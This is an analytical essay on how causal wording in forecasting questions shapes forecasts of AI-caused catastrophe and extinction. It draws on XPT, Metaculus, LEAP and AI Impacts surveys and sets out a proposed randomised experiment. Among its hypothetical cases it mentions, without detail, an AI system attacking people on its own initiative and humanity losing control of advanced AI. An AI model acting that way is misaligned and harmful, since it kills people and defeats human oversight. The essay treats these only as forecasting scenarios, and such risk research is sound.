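Take the seven cases from the previous section. Suppose that each would kill enough people to pass the question's threshold, that the deadline is 2050, and that at most one of them happens. Dana and Felix both put the chance that one happens at 20%. Dana mostly expects people to misuse AI or rely on it too much, while Felix mostly expects an AI system to attack on its own initiative. Their numbers are invented:

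| Case | Dana | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue attack | 2% | 14% |
| Pathogen | 3% | 1% |
| False alarm | 2% | 1% |
| Ordered war | 6% | 1% |
| Scattered deaths | 4% | 1% |
| Suicides | 2% | 1% |
| Famine | 1% | 1% |

Many verdicts on these cases were disputed, so each wording gives a range. The lower figure below includes only the cases that clearly count, and the higher one adds all the disputed ones.

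| Wording | Dana | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's formula | 7–14% | 16–19% |
| "Principally from the deployment" | 2–18% | 14–19% |
| "Precipitated by AI malfunction" | 2–7% | 14–17% |
| "Caused by AI" | 4–20% | 15–20% |

Felix can almost ignore the causal clause, since all his answers fall between 14% and 20%. Dana's run from 2% to 20%.

Under "principally" alone, Dana could defend any forecast from 2% to 18%, depending on how she expects the resolver to treat five disputed cases. If she gives each disputed case an even chance of counting, she should say 10.5% under FRI's formula, 10% under "principally" and 12% under "caused by AI". These forecasts are close even though quite different disasters count under each wording, so questions with similar forecasts may still have very different causal clauses.

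One clause is stricter than another if every disaster it counts also counts under the other. Moving to a stricter clause can't raise a coherent forecast. If a question writer adds a but-for condition to "caused by AI", the ordered war no longer counts, and the top of Dana's range falls from 20% to 14%, while the top of Felix's falls from 20% to 19%. But in many pairs of clauses, neither is stricter. FRI's formula counts the pathogen and not the ordered war, while a resolver applying "principally" could count the war and not the pathogen, so a forecaster could reasonably give either question the higher probability.

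The causal wording probably matters less as the death threshold rises, because scattered accidents and suicides drop out and few ways to kill nearly everyone remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Asked how AI might cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

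The closest evidence on extinction comes from AI models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models about human extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of their answers, and malicious use in almost none. The models resemble Felix, though Kauk thinks their answers largely repeat what people have written.

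### How much forecasts vary under one wording

Forecasts differ a great deal even when the causal words stay the same, which makes it hard to see the effect of changing them. XPT participants all worked from one definition of "due to AI" (assuming, as seems likely, that it also covered the catastrophe question). Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians, which participants finalised in October 2022:

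| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(The table's 88 superforecasters are eight more than the tournament's usual count.)

For 2100, the AI experts' median forecast is about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. In both groups, the median for catastrophe is four to six times the median for extinction. Leaving out a few people also changes the result. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%, but it was 0.225% among the 78 who answered a later survey.

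The experts may have read "due to AI" more broadly than the superforecasters did, which could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. If the two groups agreed about the future and differed only over which disasters count, 87% of the experts' 3% probability would have to come from extinctions that the superforecasters thought the definition excluded. Both groups also had months to notice such a misunderstanding.

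Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Differences in how participants read the definition could cause that error, since someone who counts more disasters as AI-caused may assume that everybody does. But people often overestimate how many others share their views, so the error is only weak evidence that participants read the definition differently.

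Metaculus forecasts have changed over time without any change in the wording. In the Ragnarök series, the chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that the population falls by at least 10% multiplied by the chance that AI is to blame if it does. The community predictions were once 33% and 40%, which gives about 13%. In August 2025 the first, from *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), stood at 35% among 398 forecasters. By the end of October the second had fallen to 27% among 433 forecasters, so the product was about 9.5%.

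Hadshar lists an earlier Metaculus figure of 3.99% for the same outcome, but Metaculus may have combined its users' forecasts differently then. In one calculation for a fall of more than 95% from any cause, its community prediction implied about 12%, while another aggregate it published at the time implied less than 4%.

A related Metaculus question is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The forecast was 45% in December 2024, from 241 forecasters, and 22% in August 2025.

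The largest difference between crowds comes from a lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. Among 89 audience members, the median was 50% before the event and 70% after about an hour of talk and discussion, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, so the medians are midpoints of ranges. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their question added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

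### Comparing questions with different wordings

It's tempting to put two published forecasts side by side and attribute the gap to the causal clause. For each obvious pair, something else differs too:

| Questions compared | Forecasts | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| XPT catastrophe and Ragnarök, by 2100 | 2.13% or 12%; about 9.5% | Crowd, date, and deaths versus a net fall in population |
| XPT extinction and Metaculus population below 5,000, by 2100 | 0.38% or 3%; 2% | Crowd and date (the causal clauses are nearly the same) |
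| Metaculus malfunction by 2032 and LEAP harm event by 2050 | 75%; 62% or 70% | Crowd, date, deadline, and thresholds for deaths and damage |
| The two Metaculus malfunction questions | 80%; 25% | Thresholds for deaths and damage (the causal clauses are the same) |

As of October 29, 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a population below 5,000, from 76 forecasters on lbiii's question, lay between the two XPT medians. You would expect this if Metaculus users fall between superforecasters and AI experts, so there is no sign that the small changes to the clause mattered.

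lbiii's question stood at 2%, about four times the chance of extinction from AI implied by the Ragnarök series and another Metaculus question. Multiplying the series' forecasts of 35%, 27% and 22% gives a 2.1% chance that AI principally causes a catastrophe that kills at least 95% of the population. On the other question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population ever falls below 400 million, which is roughly a 95% fall. Together these imply about a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI.

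The causal clause could explain that gap, because an extinction that needed AI's substantial involvement counts on lbiii's question even if AI wasn't the principal cause. But an AI system that has already killed 95% of humanity may be more likely to kill everyone else than a volcano or a virus would be, and the 22% covers all causes. The forecasts also came from four different crowds at different times. I'd guess that the deadliness of AI explains more of the gap than the clause does, but I can't tell from these forecasts.

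In the table's third pair, the Metaculus forecast is higher than LEAP's, although almost every difference in the text seems to favour a higher forecast from LEAP. The Metaculus median was 75% among 135 forecasters for a malfunction by 2032, while the LEAP medians were 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. LEAP's question has 18 more years to run, needs 50 deaths instead of 100, and says "AI-driven", which sounds broader than "precipitated by AI malfunction". The likely reason for the higher Metaculus forecast is that a malfunction also counts if it does $1 billion in damage, whereas the LEAP threshold is $100 billion. A single bad software update could do $1 billion in damage without killing anyone, so many Metaculus users may have been forecasting expensive failures and hardly thinking about deaths.

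The two malfunction questions share a causal clause, but the forecast falls from 80% to 25% when the threshold rises tenfold for deaths and 200-fold for damage.

Some gaps between forecasts are noise. Manifold traders once gave AI a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000, although the first can't happen without the second. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

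### With and without an AI clause

FRI's 2026 LEAP survey allows a cleaner comparison. The same panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one from AI, and both questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15% for any cause and 10% for AI.

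The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each person's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes. For the median expert, AI's share was 67% if AI progresses rapidly and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

These shares limit how much a looser causal clause could raise forecasts. Even a clause that counted every catastrophe could raise the median expert's forecast by only half in the rapid scenario, and to a little over three times its level in the slow scenario. The difference between scenarios is larger, since the median forecast for an AI catastrophe is five times as high with rapid progress (10%) as with slow progress (2%). A stricter clause could lower the forecast almost to zero, because it can exclude nearly every catastrophe.

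Some forecasters in the survey also disagreed about the causal clause itself. FRI reports that people who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming "entangled with every catastrophic pathway", so that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share rejected this and treated other dangers as independent of AI. Two forecasters who expect the same nuclear war, with AI in both armies' command systems, could therefore disagree about whether it counts as AI-caused. FRI's post describes the AI question as being about both a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and an "AI-related" one, and the high-share group's reasoning fits "AI-related" much better.

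*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, hints that changing the causal wording would move sceptics' forecasts most in relative terms. The project brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When asked instead whether more than 60% of humans would die within five years, with no cause specified, the groups gave 32% and 1%, about 1.6 times and eight times their first answers.

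Felix and Dana would show the same pattern. Removing the AI clause adds few disasters for someone who thinks AI is the main danger, but many for someone who thinks other dangers are larger. The two questions also describe different outcomes, since an existential catastrophe needn't kill 60% of humans, and 60% of humans could die without one. This could account for some of the movement.

After the XPT, FRI ran a survey that dropped the causal clause and also assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered it, and from 2% to 6% among the 20 or so AI experts. Both changes should raise the answer, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

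### Three wordings assigned at random

Randomisation removes the differences between crowds. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that respondents get some of their questions at random. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

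| What causes the outcome | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

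In both years, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median for the question about AI advances in general. The loss-of-control question looks stricter and should have drawn lower answers, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Others include deliberate misuse and a war fought with AI weapons.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect of the wording. Many respondents chose round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three questions. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control wording, because only that wording had a median of 10%.

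The means differed by 3.2 percentage points in 2023. I calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.5 points from the published standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points, but with samples of around 150, its interval just includes zero.

The 100-year deadline lowered the mean, as expected, from 16.2% to 14.4%. That difference could easily be chance. It could also be small because most respondents who worry about extinction from AI expect it within a century.

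We can't tell from the next survey whether the loss-of-control effect persists. AI Impacts again asked three versions of the question, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, answers to the general wording had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean across all three versions was 18.2%.

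Portfolio gives no separate figure for loss of control. If the versions were the same as in 2023, the loss-of-control and 100-year versions must together have averaged about the same as the general one. The loss-of-control wording could still have drawn higher answers if the 100-year wording drew lower ones. The median for an unchanged question doubled in about a year, a change as large as the difference between the two wordings in 2023.

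### Why a narrower question drew a higher answer

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in the 1990s, offers one explanation. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. If A describes the event and B describes its not happening, then:

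judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that "future AI advances causing extinction" has 1 unit of support in a forecaster's mind and the alternative has 19. The judged probability is then 1/20, or 5%. If mentioning loss of control brings a vivid story to mind and raises the support to about 2.1, the judged probability becomes 10%, even though the new description covers fewer futures.

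When researchers split an event into named parts and ask about each, the probabilities of the parts usually add up to more than the probability people gave the whole. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents seem to have given a single named part a higher probability than the whole, which would be an unusually strong version of the effect.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may illustrate the usual version. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 named AI risks. They judged that 18 of the risks were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if business continued as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. FRI's panel was asked about AI-driven harm as a whole, and put the chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at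 about 25% at most.

The gap is in the direction that support theory predicts, but this comparison doesn't test the theory, because the panels were different and the risks overlap. If one disaster would make all 18 happen at once, the total could be barely above 10%.

The AI Impacts result has at least two other explanations. One is that respondents may have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given. They would then have estimated the probability of extinction if control fails, which should be higher than the probability that both happen.

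Another possible explanation is that the second question is not narrower than the first. "Future AI advances" names a technology as the cause, while "human inability to control" names a human failing. Someone who holds people responsible for what they build might attribute extinction to that failing rather than to the advances, and so count a rogue attack under the second wording but hesitate to count it under the first. If this explanation is right, the survey did measure an effect of causal wording, and the second wording was the looser one, though it looks stricter.

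The result alone can't distinguish these explanations. It also provides little evidence about the but-for test, substantial contribution and proximate cause, because both questions used the verb "causing" and differed only in the cause they named.

Causal clauses are clearest when they list what they cover, such as loss of control, help with weapons and accidents in critical systems. This kind of list should help forecasters agree about which disasters count, but if support theory is right, it may also raise their forecasts by bringing those disasters to mind. A list of exclusions might not offset this increase, since it names vivid disasters too.

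Kauk's survey of language models has a related problem. It used the general AI Impacts wording and got a median answer of 10%, double that of the AI researchers in 2023. But the same prompt then described four causes of catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism and deceptive AI, and asked each model to pick one. A model processes the whole prompt before it answers, so the models' input included several routes to catastrophe that the researchers' question didn't mention.

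### Odds, percentages and examples

The way people give their answers can affect a forecast far more than what the question says. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* recounts a separate survey of the public, included in the XPT's 2023 report, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their median estimate was 5% in one version of the survey and 1 in 15 million in the other, which asked for the answer differently, a ratio of 750,000.

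The version with the lower answers used odds instead of a percentage and included example odds of unlikely events, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. With a percentage scale, people who think something is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those are the small numbers they normally use. Examples of rare events give them smaller numbers to choose from.

By comparison, changing "AI advances" to "inability to control" doubled a median. I wouldn't conclude that causal wording is unimportant, because people who have never thought in terms of one in a million are probably much easier to sway than forecasters who do so every week. AI researchers may also be harder to sway because of their quantitative training. But this result means that comparing two causal clauses is uninformative if one question asks for odds and the other for a percentage.

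Showing experts earlier estimates can also pull their forecasts towards a number. The background material for the XPT's AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' final median for extinction was 3%. If someone repeated the question with both a new causal clause and a different list of estimates, it would be hard to tell which change had moved the forecasts.

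### How people read causal words

A change in wording can affect forecasts only if forecasters interpret the new words differently. If they don't notice the difference between "caused by" and "would not have occurred but for", their forecasts won't reflect it.

In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that "results from" requires but-for causation in ordinary English. The legal scholar James Macleod tested such claims with survey experiments in *Ordinary Causation* (2019) and concluded that the Court had misjudged ordinary usage, because people don't treat but-for causation as a requirement.

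The motion-detector experiment from the section on proximate cause fits that conclusion. Billy was never a but-for cause, because Suzy alone would have set off the alarm, yet participants' ratings of him depended on his boss's instructions. If participants had applied the but-for test, those instructions would have made no difference.

This suggests that many people will read "caused by AI" in a forecasting question, if it has no definition, more loosely than a lawyer who follows *Burrage*. They may count deaths from a pathogen that a group designed with a model's help, even if the group could have used textbooks, and deaths from a war that the army would have won with ordinary weapons. With Dana's numbers, dropping the but-for requirement can add the six percentage points for the ordered war.

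People may also read "caused" more strictly in other cases, since an abnormal act can make other causes seem weaker. A forecaster might leave out the pathogen deaths even when AI was necessary, because the decision to kill two million people stands out far more than the model's help. Replacing "caused" with an explicit but-for clause could therefore lower one person's forecast and raise another's. If about as many forecasts rose as fell, the median might not move, and a researcher who looked only at medians would wrongly conclude that the wording didn't affect anyone's forecast.

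### An experiment on the causal clause

To isolate the effect of causal wording, a researcher could randomly give forecasters one of five versions of a question. Every version would have the same headline, background material and way of entering a probability, and would ask about the same outcome, say a million deaths within one year by 2050, with no alternative threshold in dollars. One version would say only that AI "caused" the deaths. Three others would require, respectively, that the deaths would not have happened without AI, that AI contributed substantially whether or not they would have happened anyway, or that AI was the principal cause. The fifth would have no causal clause and would set an upper limit for the rest.

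After giving a forecast, each person would see short descriptions of disasters like the seven cases, say which of them count, and give a probability for each. The order matters, because descriptions shown first could raise the forecasts. With these answers the researcher could separate two reasons for a small effect:

- If people count the same cases under every clause, they aren't noticing the wording.
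- If they count different cases but give the same forecast, they understand the wording and aren't using it.

The researcher could also check whether each forecast is close to the sum of the probabilities for the cases the forecaster counted. A forecast far above that sum might mean the list missed some disasters. A forecast far below it would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the descriptions had made each case seem more likely.

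The experiment would need about 1,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in means, and about 360 per version for a five-point difference. These figures assume that answers vary as much as they did in the AI Impacts survey, where the standard deviation was about 24 percentage points. A survey as large as AI Impacts' 2023 one, in which about 2,600 people answered an extinction question, could compare two or three clauses. A sample of 76, the number of people who forecast on lbiii's question, could detect only a very large effect.

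Asking each person about two clauses would require fewer participants. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 200 people would be enough to detect a three-point difference. But people who see both versions know that the wording changed, and may adjust their answers to look consistent. Their answers would measure how much they think the wording should change their forecasts, instead of the actual change that the randomised design would measure.

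A small test of how the causal wording affects forecasts could run in an existing panel. FRI's post on the LEAP survey used both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related" for what seems to be a single question. In a later wave, half of the panel could see one phrase and half the other.

Researchers could cheaply pilot the wordings on language models, in line with Kauk's recommendation to run tests with varied wording. The models' answers vary much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and a researcher can give each model every version in separate conversations, so it can't adjust its answer to match an earlier one. Kauk collected more than 3,000 answers in a day. Such a pilot could show which wordings are worth testing on people, though a model trained on thousands of legal opinions might apply a but-for clause more faithfully than a human forecaster.
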